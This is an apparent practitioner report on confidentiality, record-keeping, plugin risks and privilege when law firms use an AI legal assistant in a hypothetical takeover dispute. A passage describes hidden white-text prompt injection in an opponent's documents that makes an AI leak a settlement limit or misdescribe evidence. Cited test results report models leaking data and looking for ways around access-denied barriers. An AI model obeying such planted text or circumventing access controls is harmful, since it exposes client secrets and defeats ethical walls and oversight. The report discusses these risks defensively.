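The same records can help an opponent. Suppose the associate asked Astra for Law whether the offer letter could call $32 the bidder's "best and final" price, then decided against it and deleted the phrase. The letter would be harmless, but if the former shareholders sued and obtained the chat, they would have a written record of the bidder's lawyer considering a false statement. Privilege might protect the chat, and the shareholders couldn't obtain it if the firm had properly kept no record of it.

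In a case decided on 28 August 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery, a leading US court for corporate disputes, had both the official minutes of a company's board meetings and AI transcripts of the same meetings. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) explains that the transcription effectively created an alternate record. A transcript can complicate the official record because it can include everything the directors said, not just the agreed reasons that minutes usually give.

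ChatGPT's record mode could produce the same conflict. OpenAI deletes the audio immediately after transcribing it, which removes one sensitive copy but also the best way to correct a mistake. If the transcript has "forty" where the chief executive said "fourteen", nobody can check it against the recording. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on AI recording, transcription and summarisation. For a secret takeover, the safest policy is probably to leave record mode off and have a lawyer write the note.

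Litigation may require a firm to stop deleting records, so deleting everything quickly won't solve the problem. Once a party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence, and lawyers call the instruction to do so a litigation hold. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party loses irreplaceable electronic information because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, apply only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A client's hold will often cover its law firm's files too, since the client usually has the right to ask for them.

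A legal hold can come too late to preserve a ChatGPT conversation. If the former shareholders threaten to sue on 10 January, the firm's 90-day policy will already have removed the associate's 1 October chat from her account. OpenAI might still have a copy until about 29 January, so the firm would have to ask for it immediately and might not get it back. If the threat arrived on 10 December instead, the firm could export the chat that afternoon. It should not rely on an email asking lawyers to leave their chats alone, because someone could still delete the evidence by accident. An outside archive with a legal-hold feature, such as Theta Lake's, is safer because it can preserve its own copy.

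A hold also overrides a client's ordinary instruction to delete. If the bidder had told the firm to destroy all AI chats once the deal closed, the firm would have to suspend that instruction when a lawsuit became likely. It is better to explain this exception in the engagement letter than after a hold begins.

### Logging under zero data retention

For the data-room reviewer, by contrast, zero data retention means that OpenAI keeps no ordinary copy of the questions and answers, so a supervisor, a client's auditor or a court may have nothing to examine unless the firm makes its own record. The firm therefore controls what records exist, but it also has to design, secure and eventually delete them. If it uses Private Safety Processing, it also has to manage the separate monitoring store.

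The firm could start by splitting the log in two. An activity log would record the user, the time, the matter number, the documents searched, the model and the project's retention setting. The full questions and answers would go into the matter's file in the document system, behind the same ethical wall as the deal's other documents. An administrator investigating a fault could then read the activity log without learning what the bidder was willing to pay. A partner on the bidder's team could still open the full exchange to check the associate's work.

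Even the short log can disclose a secret bid, for example if a row connects the bidder's name to a document called "manufacturer supply contract". Firms already give secret deals code names, and the tool should use them for matters, folders and files.

How long the firm should keep the full exchanges depends on how the lawyers used them. An answer that went into advice belongs in the client file for as long as the firm keeps the file. A failed search or an abandoned draft usually doesn't, and the firm could delete those after, say, 60 days unless a legal hold applied. That would give a partner time to review the work without the firm keeping it permanently. The firm should choose the period before a dispute arises and apply it to every matter, since a sudden purge just before a lawsuit looks much worse than routine deletion.

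## Client data in plugins and other vendors' products

Even a firm that sets up its workspace and ethical walls carefully can send client material to a third company when ChatGPT calls a plugin or when the firm uses a legal product whose vendor calls OpenAI's API.

In OpenAI's terminology, an app connects ChatGPT to an outside service such as a document system. A plugin is a package that may contain apps, written instructions called skills, or both. New questions about confidentiality come mainly from the apps, because they exchange data with another company.

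### What a plugin sends and what comes back

Suppose the firm keeps its documents in iManage and enables the iManage plugin. The associate asks ChatGPT which of the manufacturer's supply contracts would end if the bidder bought the company. The model writes a search request, OpenAI's servers send it to iManage, and iManage returns matching passages for the model to use in its answer.

The request may contain more than the associate's question. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, an app may use relevant context from the conversation and, if memory is on, from the user's saved memories. It may also see the user's IP address, browser type and approximate location. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) says an app gets only what the model puts in a particular request, not a continuous feed of memories. But the model selects what is relevant without information about which facts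 the bidder considers secret.

Sending client details to iManage may do little harm, because iManage already holds the firm's files. The risk is greater with research plugins. Ambrogi lists several that search public law, including CourtListener and Descrybe. If the model looks for a court decision by sending one of them a question that names both the bidder and the manufacturer, it discloses an unannounced deal to an outside company.

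OpenAI treats retrieved passages like the rest of the chat, so they stay for as long as the workspace's retention policy allows. ChatGPT may also save facts from an app to memory, unless the app prevents this, and may use them to write web searches. If a lawyer reads the bidder's files through a plugin and then asks for recent news about the manufacturer, the resulting search could include something from those files.

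One question can therefore leave several copies under different terms:

| Copy | Who holds it | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| The request, with any added context | The plugin's vendor | The vendor's terms and its contract with the firm |
| Passages returned to the chat | OpenAI | The firm's Enterprise contract and retention policy |
| Log of the request and response, where the app supports it | OpenAI for 30 days, then the firm if it exported the log | OpenAI's terms, then the firm's own policy |
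| A draft saved back to the document system | The document system's vendor | The firm's contract with that vendor |

OpenAI does not control how long an outside developer stores the data it receives. A firm's choice of storage region doesn't bind the developer either, so a workspace with European data residency can still send a request to a server outside Europe. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) apply to those who build and run custom apps, but they are an agreement between the developer and OpenAI. A firm that wants a promise it can enforce should get one directly from the developer.

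### Whether the source system's permissions carry over

iManage's press release, in Legal Futures' *iManage to deliver governed AI-powered knowledge work in ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026), promises that existing permissions, ethical walls and audit trails "remain in place". Users can search only the content they are authorised to open. They can also file drafts and save new versions of documents, so a mistake by the model could put the bidder's draft in the wrong matter's folder, where the wrong people have permission to read it.

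The plugin also uses iManage's map of connections across a firm's content and activity, so ChatGPT can bring up related work and earlier matters. As with NetDocuments' context graph, the firm should check that the map hides links to walled matters as well as the files in them.

Everlaw, which hosts evidence for lawsuits, makes a similar promise. Sullivan (2026), in *Everlaw Brings Frontier AI Closer to the Evidence with ChatGPT Plugin*, writes for the company that users and their agents can see exactly what the user would see after logging in to Everlaw. Sullivan adds that ChatGPT reads documents on demand, so no one needs to export or copy them. That may be true of whole documents, but the passages ChatGPT retrieves stay in the chat, as uploaded files do, even if the lawyer later loses access in Everlaw.

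Permissions are less clear for Litera's plugin, which lets users ask about their firm's experience, relationships and people. Ambrogi's short description does not cover them. They matter because an innocent question such as "Who has worked with this manufacturer?" could reveal the bid even if the user never opens a deal document. A firm should ask Litera how the plugin handles permissions, and get the answer in writing, before enabling it for both teams.

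These promises also depend on how the firm connects the plugin. Some apps use each lawyer's own account, while others can use one connection that an administrator manages. If every request reaches the document system through a shared account, the system may apply that account's permissions instead of the lawyer's, so individual logins are safer for a firm with ethical walls.

### Buying Astra through Harvey or Legora

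A firm can also use OpenAI's models without its own OpenAI account. If it subscribes to Harvey or Legora, for example, a lawyer types into the vendor's product, and the vendor sends a request to OpenAI. The client has a contract with the firm, the firm has one with the vendor, and the vendor has one with OpenAI.

| Parties | Contract | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Client and firm | Engagement letter and client guidelines | Whether the firm may use AI, and with which vendors |
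| Firm and vendor | Subscription agreement | What the vendor stores, who may read it and when the vendor deletes it |
| Vendor and OpenAI | API agreement, with ZDR if approved | What OpenAI keeps from the vendor's requests |

Zero data retention in a vendor's contract with OpenAI limits what OpenAI keeps and has no effect on the vendor's own database. Harvey wrote in March that its agents keep context between sessions, so someone has to store that context. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that it uses OpenAI with zero retention while keeping every question, document and answer itself.

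If the bidder's team had used such a product to draft the offer letter, the vendor might have the whole exchange, including the board paper, even though OpenAI had no copy. In their lawsuit, the manufacturer's former shareholders could then demand the exchange from the vendor or the firm.

The firm also has no direct contract with OpenAI in this arrangement. If OpenAI kept data it had promised the vendor it would delete, the firm would probably have to complain to the vendor, and the vendor's contract might limit its liability for its suppliers' actions. The firm should ask for the vendor's list of subcontractors, since a vendor may send some requests to other model makers with different retention terms.

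The two routes can overlap, because Harvey and Legora also launched ChatGPT plugins. If a lawyer calls the Harvey plugin from ChatGPT, and Harvey's software uses an OpenAI model to answer, the same client text could reach OpenAI twice. The firm's Enterprise contract would cover the chat, and Harvey's API contract would cover Harvey's request to the model, so OpenAI might keep one copy for months and discard the other immediately.

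### Instructions hidden in an opponent's documents

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions for an AI model into material the model will read. The model receives both the lawyer's question and the text of a document, and may follow a sentence in the document as an instruction.

In the shareholders' lawsuit, suppose the other side hands over 40,000 documents and the firm loads them into Everlaw. The associate asks ChatGPT to use the plugin to summarise the emails about price. One email contains an instruction in white text on a white background, which the associate can't see but the model reads. The instruction is for any AI system to look for the bidder's settlement limit and include the figure in a web search.

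If the associate has also connected iManage, the model can reach the firm's private memo on settlement. Neither the permission check nor an ethical wall would stop the attack, because it misuses the associate's legitimate access to the memo.

A reputable opponent would be foolish to try this, since the hidden line would remain in the evidence for a judge to see, but the documents an opponent produces also contain text by many other people. For example, they may include a CV in which a job applicant hid instructions years ago to fool recruitment software. Some attacks would also be harder to notice. A hidden instruction to describe an email as irrelevant would send nothing outside the firm, but it could make the associate miss the best evidence in the case.

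OpenAI trains its models to give trusted instructions priority over text in documents. It also blocks links to untrusted destinations and asks for approval before consequential actions. Administrators can add fixed rules, such as one that lets an email tool write only to addresses at approved domains. Such a rule still applies when the model has been fooled. OpenAI acknowledges in *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* that its measures do not eliminate the risk.

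The firm can limit what an attack could reach by keeping the opponent's documents separate from its own. For example, it could give the people who review the production a role that includes Everlaw but not iManage.

### How often attacks on Astra succeed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of prompt injection through outside content. In OpenAI's internal test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red wrote the malicious instructions. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of the attacks. The earlier figure, apparently for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 96.23 per cent. The failure rate fell from about one in 27 attacks to about one in 476. However, OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model may do worse against an attacker with different methods.

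The security company Gray Swan ran the other test, using 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. The attacks covered coding, computer use and tool use, and tried to cause harms such as stealing or destroying data. Gray Swan estimated how often at least one attack would succeed if the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario. The estimated rate was 8.5 per cent for Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

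For litigation, the Gray Swan figure is the more useful of the two because an opponent can try more than once, so a high score on single attempts is not enough. Even at the lower failure rate in OpenAI's own test, 100 independent attacks spread through a production would have about a 19 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attacks would not be independent, and most productions probably contain none.

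### Disclosure without an attacker

A model can also disclose client information by mistake. The associate might ask ChatGPT to send a summary to "the deal team" when the firm's messaging system has two groups with similar names.

OpenAI tested for errors of this kind in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. It made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each task had a safe solution. It also ran the tests with the confirmation policy that users get by default, which sets out when the model should ask the user before acting.

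| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every row. The risk that matters most to a law firm is data exfiltration, which means sending information where it should not go. The confirmation policy did not reduce Astra's exfiltration rate, which was 4.3 per cent without the policy and 4.5 per cent with it. In the default setup, Astra's rate was about half its predecessor's.

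On its product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89 per cent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7 per cent less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The 89 per cent reduction is larger than those calculated from the system card's overall figures, which are about 82 per cent without the confirmation policy and 63 per cent with it. OpenAI ran the 89 per cent comparison during training, so it may have used an earlier version of the model or different tasks.

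The product page gives no underlying rates, and a relative reduction means little without them. A fall of 89 per cent could take a model from 50 failures in 100 tasks to between five and six, or from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000. A firm might accept only the second result. If misdirecting a lunch invitation and misdirecting a board paper both count as failures, the percentage also gives them equal weight. The system card's absolute rates are more informative, but they come from tasks designed to provoke failures and do not predict how often Astra would leak information in ordinary legal work.

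The system card also reports a test relevant to ethical walls, in which OpenAI examined what models do after meeting a barrier such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards that might have stopped the model. Still, if iManage denies someone on the factory buyer's team access to the bidder's board paper, a model might search for the same facts elsewhere and find the copy that the associate misfiled in a general folder.

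These tests covered GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published them two weeks before it announced the legal configuration. They do not show whether the added legal instructions make either problem better or worse.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, which seems to include plugins. The company modelled this monitoring on its internal system, which alerts staff who can stop the model. A firm relying on the exclusion from human review should ask whether anyone at OpenAI can read a plugin conversation that triggers an alert.

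### Questions to answer before enabling a plugin

In ChatGPT Enterprise, new plugins and apps are generally off until an administrator enables them, although new workspaces start with a selection of apps already on. Before changing a plugin's setting, or leaving a default in place, the firm should be able to answer these questions:

- **Which company receives the request, and what has it agreed to?** An existing iManage contract may cover stored documents without mentioning questions that arrive from ChatGPT.
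- **Whose login does the plugin use?** If the answer is a shared account, the firm needs proof that the source system still checks each lawyer's own permissions.
- **What may the plugin change?** Where the app supports it, administrators can allow reading but not writing, and can block actions that the vendor adds later. They should also check the approval setting, because one option lets ChatGPT take low-risk actions without asking.
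- **What else can the same user reach?** A plugin that reads an opponent's documents is more dangerous alongside one that reads the client's files or sends email.
- **Will the firm have a record?** OpenAI's sample log lists the titles and addresses of the documents an app returned, which would help trace a leak. But coverage varies by app, and OpenAI keeps each log file for only 30 days, so the firm should start exporting before lawyers start using the plugin.
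- **Do the same limits apply in Codex?** OpenAI treats Codex as a separate system to administer, and a Codex plugin can include scripts that run automatically. Somebody should read those scripts first.
- **Has anyone tested it from both sides of a wall?** OpenAI recommends a pilot in which people with different access run the same prompts. The firm could include one lawyer from the bidder's team and one from the factory buyer's, and have someone outside both teams compare the answers.

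## Whether attorney-client privilege survives use of the tool

The most valuable document in the former shareholders' lawsuit may be an email the chief executive sent the firm before the bid, asking whether the offer letter had to mention the $40 ceiling. The email was privileged when it reached the firm. But if the associate pasted it into Astra for Law and asked for a draft reply, the shareholders can argue that the bidder lost the privilege once the text went to OpenAI.

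A judge decides whether privilege applies, so OpenAI's settings can't settle the question. Judges began ruling on privilege and generative AI only in February 2026. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counted at least eight opinions in about four months. All came from trial courts, none had been reviewed on appeal, and none binds other courts.

### What privilege requires and how a client loses it

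Attorney-client privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to get or give legal advice, intended to be confidential, and kept confidential. Whoever claims the privilege has to prove each of these conditions. Courts interpret them narrowly because privilege keeps relevant evidence out of a case.

A client who voluntarily discloses a privileged communication to a third party generally waives the privilege. If the chief executive forwards the email to a friend, the shareholders can demand it, even if the friend never tells anyone. But lawyers need other people's help, so a client does not waive the privilege when a secretary types the firm's reply or an interpreter translates it. The dispute about AI is largely over whether OpenAI is more like the friend or the interpreter.

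Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. A party waives it only by showing the material to an opponent or sharing it in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it. The bidder would keep this protection if the friend read a lawyer's memo on how to answer the shareholders' claim. But work-product protection rarely covers deal papers, so the team that drafted the offer letter must rely almost entirely on privilege.

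The bidder might add that an associate can't waive the privilege because it belongs to the client. That argument would help more if she had ignored the bidder's instructions than if she was doing the job the bidder hired the firm to do, because lawyers generally have implied authority to make the disclosures their work requires.

### United States v. Heppner

Federal prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a corporate executive, with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. After Heppner received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target, he used the publicly available version of Claude to write reports on his possible defences. His lawyers had not suggested doing this, but he later shared the reports with them. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

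In *United States v. Heppner*, Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege for three reasons: he had typed in information they had given him, he had created the documents to talk to them, and he had later shared the contents with them. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled against him on 10 February 2026. In written reasons a week later, Rakoff (2026) found that the documents failed at least two of the three conditions for privilege, and perhaps all three.

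Heppner had been communicating with Claude, which is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated his privilege claim. Some commentators had argued that a chatbot is only software, like an online word processor, but Rakoff answered that using a word processor isn't privileged in itself either. He added that every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline.

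The exchanges were not confidential either. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators. The policy allowed disclosure in connection with disputes and litigation even without a subpoena. Rakoff also cited a January 2026 ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The court in that case found that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations which they voluntarily share with a public AI platform and which the platform keeps in the normal course of business.

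The purpose of the exchanges was harder to decide. Because Heppner had acted on his own, Rakoff asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, not whether he planned to consult his lawyers later. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers.

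The most worrying passage for law firms is a footnote. Heppner's lawyers had said that the documents contained information they had given him. Rakoff replied in the footnote that even if this information was privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by typing it into Claude, just as if he had told any other outsider. Read literally, this reasoning would also apply to an associate who pastes a client's email into a chatbot.

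The footnote is short, however, and relies on few facts. Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* that Rakoff did not consider whether Heppner was preparing a message to his lawyer, how prominent Anthropic's terms were, whether Heppner had opted out of training, or whether anyone at Anthropic would ever have read the material.

Rakoff also made a remark that helps law firms. He wrote that Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional who acts as a lawyer's agent within the privilege if counsel had directed Heppner to use it. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats this as an invitation to lawyers. But the remark is cautious, and Rakoff did not need it to decide the case, so even a court inclined to follow *Heppner* could ignore it.

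Rakoff also refused to treat the documents as work product. Heppner's lawyers had neither written nor requested them, and conceded that the documents later influenced their strategy but did not reflect it when Heppner created them. A magistrate judge in the same court had ruled in 2021 that work-product protection does not require a lawyer's direction, but Rakoff disagreed. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) called this part of the decision surprising. The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party as well as by its lawyer, which is one reason civil courts have tended not to follow Rakoff on this point.

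### The argument for a lawyer's confidential use

Heppner used Claude without a lawyer's involvement and under a public privacy policy. A firm using Astra for Law can argue that its position differs on both points and that it waives nothing. The argument has three premises:

1. OpenAI acts as the lawyer's agent, or its software is the lawyer's tool, so sending it the email does not disclose the email to an outsider.
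2. The firm's contract gives the firm and the client good reason to expect that OpenAI will keep the email confidential.
3. The associate used the software to give the client legal advice.

If all three are true, the chief executive's email stays privileged, and so does the associate's draft reply.

**Agent or tool.** The usual authority for treating a helper as the lawyer's agent is *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. An accountant employed by a tax law firm had refused to tell a grand jury what a client told him. The court compared him to an interpreter. The privilege could cover the conversation if the client spoke to him in confidence so that the lawyer could understand the client's affairs and give advice, but not if the client wanted the accountant's own advice.

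The same court read this protection narrowly in *United States v. Ackert* (1999). A company's tax lawyer had talked to an investment banker to learn more about a proposed deal. The banker's information helped the lawyer advise the company, but the court found no privilege because the banker was not helping the lawyer understand what the client had said. An AI model resembles Kovel's accountant when it turns the bidder's tangled spreadsheets into a summary the associate can use, but it looks more like Ackert's banker when she asks it what premium buyers usually pay for a manufacturer.

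Rakoff's demand for a trusting human relationship, which nobody has with a model, seems a weaker objection when a law firm uses the tool. Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative, apart from his lawyers. The bidder and the firm already have the relationship that the privilege protects, so the associate's software doesn't have to supply another.

Calling the model a tool avoids the question of agency, since a tool such as a dictation machine owes no fiduciary duties. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) notes that courts have used both descriptions and that the choice between them could become important. The tool description is weaker when a company operates the tool. If OpenAI's employees can read what the associate types, the shareholders will say that she has disclosed it to those employees.

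Lawyers had a similar worry about whether they could reasonably expect email to stay confidential, since it passes through companies that could technically read it. New York's civil procedure law now provides that a privileged communication doesn't lose its protection merely because it is electronic or because people needed to deliver it may have access to its content. California has a similar statute, which also mentions people who store the communication. Cloud storage is another analogy, because a firm that keeps its files on another company's servers does not ordinarily expect to lose privilege in them.

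These statutes may not settle the shareholders' case. They protect communications between lawyer and client, and the associate sent the prompt to neither a lawyer nor a client. Federal courts also generally apply federal privilege law to federal claims, so New York's statute would not automatically apply to a securities suit in Manhattan.

AI services also differ from storage because OpenAI's model has to process a document's contents to answer, and its classifiers may check them for misuse. A storage company can do its job without examining what a document means. Still, email providers have long scanned messages for spam and viruses, so automated processing alone is a weak reason to find a waiver, and a person's ability to read the text is a stronger one.

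The most serious criticism is that vendors' terms undermine any expectation of confidentiality. JD Supra's *Pause Before You Prompt* points out that the government-disclosure language Rakoff relied on also appears in the policies of many other AI tools and software products, including enterprise versions. If that language defeats confidentiality, a paid business account may not preserve it.

Texas Lawbook replies that this reasoning "proves too much" because cloud storage and email companies reserve similar rights, so almost nothing a litigant prepares on a computer would stay protected. That article is about work product, but its point applies to privilege too. A client should not lose the privilege because a provider promises to obey valid court orders, since law firms have to obey them as well. But the policy in *Heppner* also allowed Anthropic to disclose data in a dispute when no court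 had required it. A firm negotiating with OpenAI should try to remove any such term.

Older cases suggest that the breadth of a provider's rights matters. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that customers could reasonably expect privacy in their email even though the provider could access it. The court added that some agreements might be broad enough to defeat that expectation. In 2005 a New York bankruptcy court considered emails that executives had sent to their personal lawyers on their company's system. It asked whether the company banned personal use, monitored messages, gave others a right of access, and told employees about its policies. *Warshak* involved police searches and the New York case involved an employer's email system, but both give the shareholders a reason to read OpenAI's contract closely.

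A law firm can usually show easily that the communication was for **legal advice**, because the chief executive asked a legal question and the associate was trying to answer it. This is harder when the work mixes legal and business questions. If the bidder asks the firm whether a $32 offer would look insulting, that is mainly a business question, even when a lawyer puts it to an AI model. Sidley points out that even a confidential enterprise platform does not make a discussion of legal strategy privileged if the other conditions are missing.

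The argument is convincing for a firm that has good contract terms and uses the tool for a client's legal work. Its premise most open to attack is the expectation of confidentiality, which depends on a document that OpenAI wrote. The reasoning in *Heppner* does not settle whether privilege survives, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists both an attorney's own use and use of a non-public tool among the questions the case left open.

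If a court found a waiver, the bidder would not necessarily lose privilege over every communication with the firm. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a lawyer had published a book about a client's case. The federal appeals court in New York limited the waiver to what the book disclosed, because the client had not used the disclosure in court. Under that approach, the shareholders would get the email the associate pasted, but not the rest of the correspondence.

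### Rulings on AI and work product

On the day that Rakoff ruled from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected another person's AI use from disclosure. Sohyon Warner was suing a former employer without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT for the case. The defendants demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, denied their request because it came too late and because the material had little or no relevance and was work product.

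The defendants argued that Warner had waived the protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that a waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. Those administrators did not matter because they were not Warner's opponents. They might matter a great deal for attorney-client privilege, since disclosure to any outsider can waive it, but Patti did not decide that question.

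Several courts then took Patti's side of the disagreement:

| Case | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Morgan v. V2X* (federal, Colorado, 30 March 2026) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tym v. Cerno* | A plaintiff preparing his own filings | Protected, in a ruling limited to that case |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy* (Texas Business Court, 3 June 2026) | A company's representative who was not a lawyer | Most of the ChatGPT conversations protected after the judge read them |
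| *Assini v. Hayward* | A defendant without a lawyer | Subpoena to OpenAI for his account materials quashed |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach* (federal, Florida, 21 October 2026) | A defendant in a defamation case | No blanket protection, so he must justify each document |

*Tate* is especially useful to companies because the person using ChatGPT was not self-represented. Ogletree reports that Judge Grant Dorfman said he disagreed with *Heppner* but also relied on Texas having its own standard for work product. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes the decision as a minute entry, a short note on the court's docket, which makes it a weak basis for advice outside Texas. Dorfman also required the company to identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

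Many firms worry that an opponent will skip the lawyer and demand the chats from OpenAI. The court in *Assini* blocked such a demand, but it did so for someone preparing their own case. The shareholders would argue that the associate's chats about the offer letter came before any dispute and were not preparation for litigation.

In *Fontainebleau*, the defendant, media personality Shmuley Boteach, tried to protect all his conversations with AI platforms. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) reports that the court held that protection depends on why a person created each document, not on the software they used. Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats* reports that the hotel company may obtain some of the chats, which could help show whether Boteach intended to harm it. This seems the most sensible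 approach of the group, because a lawyer can use the same chat window for legal work and personal errands.

Two earlier California copyright cases dealt with lawyers' own prompts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors' lawyers had tested ChatGPT before suing. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), music publishers had tested Claude. National Law Review explains that the *Concord* court followed *Tremblay* in treating attorneys' prompts as opinion work product, which gets the strongest protection. The publishers lost that protection only for specific prompts they had relied on through a witness. Dechert adds that an AI tool's settings can also qualify.

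In both cases, the opponent was the company that made the model being tested, so the prompts had presumably passed through its systems. If lawyers can keep work-product protection there, they should also keep it when they use OpenAI's service against former shareholders of a manufacturer. However, neither case establishes that a client's confidential email stays privileged.

Expert witnesses get much less protection. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the court ordered production of the prompts an expert had used in her analysis, because an opponent may examine an expert's methods. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a district judge's ruling that prompts are part of the basis for an expert's opinions when her team uses them to choose which documents she reviews. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. If the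 bidder hires a valuation expert for the shareholders' case, the firm should give the expert a separate workspace, save every prompt, and keep its own strategy out of that workspace.

### Four ways the bidder's material could reach a model

Suppose the chief executive uses a personal ChatGPT account to ask whether the offer letter must mention the ceiling, then forwards the answer to the firm and asks if it is right. His email to the firm is privileged, but the chat probably isn't, because he consulted a chatbot on his own initiative and under consumer terms, much as Heppner did. If he also pasted the firm's advice into the chat, the shareholders could use Rakoff's footnote to argue that he had waived the privilege in that advice.

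Work-product protection would not help him while the bid was only a business transaction. If he used the account after the shareholders had threatened to sue, a judge who followed *Heppner* would order him to produce the chat, but one who followed *Tate* might protect it.

**The chief executive uses the tool because the firm told him to.** After the shareholders sue, the firm's litigators ask him to organise his recollections of the board's discussions into a chronology that they need for their advice. Rakoff described this situation in his remark about agents. Even the narrow view of work product in *Heppner* covers material that a client prepares at counsel's request, as he does here.

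Direction from counsel does not change the account's terms, however. The confidentiality problem remains if the chief executive uses a personal account whose provider may train on his recollections and disclose them. Before he starts, the firm should send him written instructions on which business account to use and what to write, because a letter written after the subpoena arrives will look like an excuse.

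Debevoise & Plimpton's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) recommends that people working at counsel's direction say so in their prompts. The statement is easy to add and creates useful evidence of that direction. It won't help if it is false, and it will soon become worthless if employees paste it above every question.

If the associate pastes the email into ChatGPT Enterprise, a court would probably find no waiver, because the bidder has a lawyer, the lawyer is answering a legal question, and the firm's contract restricts what OpenAI may do with the text. Mukhi and colleagues think a closed system that does not permit disclosure to third parties should be "readily distinguishable" from the public tools in the February cases. Debevoise & Plimpton are more cautious, saying that enterprise versions should strengthen a privilege claim but don't guarantee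 it.

The more cautious view is safer to repeat to a client. OpenAI stores the conversation, and its staff can open it in limited circumstances, which gives the shareholders a basis for arguing against privilege. None of the four rulings in Crowell & Moring's tracker concerns a lawyer's use of an enterprise account for a client. The tracker omits several known cases, so this is only weak evidence that no court has decided the question.

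Privilege also won't cover everything in the chat. The board paper was an ordinary business record before the bidder sent it to the firm, and it does not become privileged because a lawyer uploads it. The associate's question about the paper's legal consequences may still be privileged. If the shareholders win access to the conversation, the firm may need to redact the privileged parts instead of withholding or producing the whole.

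The firm's claim to privilege is strongest when the associate uses the API with zero data retention, because this is evidence that OpenAI's employees had no chance to read the text. The legal test is still whether the text was disclosed, not whether it was stored. The chief executive would waive the privilege by reading the email aloud to a friend, even though that creates no copy.

Brief retention also leaves OpenAI with little to hand over, so the firm may never need to litigate whether privilege was waived for OpenAI's records. If the shareholders demand the firm's own log, the firm will have to show that each entry is privileged or work product. It won't be able to show this for an entry such as a search for restaurants near the courthouse, even if OpenAI held the search only briefly.

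### Which facts about the controls would matter

The table shows how much weight a court would probably give the facts a firm might put forward. These predictions draw mainly on *Heppner* because no court has yet examined the controls for Astra for Law.

| Fact | Why it might matter | Likely weight |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has a contractual duty to keep content confidential | It supports a reasonable expectation of confidentiality | High |
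| OpenAI may not train on the content | Rakoff relied on Anthropic's right to do so | High |
| OpenAI may disclose content only when the law requires it | Rakoff relied on a right to disclose without a subpoena | High |
| OpenAI's staff can't ordinarily read the content | It makes the service look more like a tool than an outsider | High |
| OpenAI deletes the content quickly | It limits access, but email providers also keep messages | Moderate |
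| The firm holds the encryption keys | It shows care, but may not stop the provider's software or staff from reading text | Low to moderate |
| OpenAI stores the content in a chosen country | It affects which government can demand the data, not whether the firm disclosed it | Low |
| OpenAI calls the controls "legal-grade" or admitted the firm to its Trusted Access Program | Neither restricts what OpenAI may do with the content | None |

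A firm that tells a judge that nobody at OpenAI can read its chats will lose credibility if the contract lets staff read flagged ones. The firm should state the exception and explain that it did not apply to the conversation in dispute.

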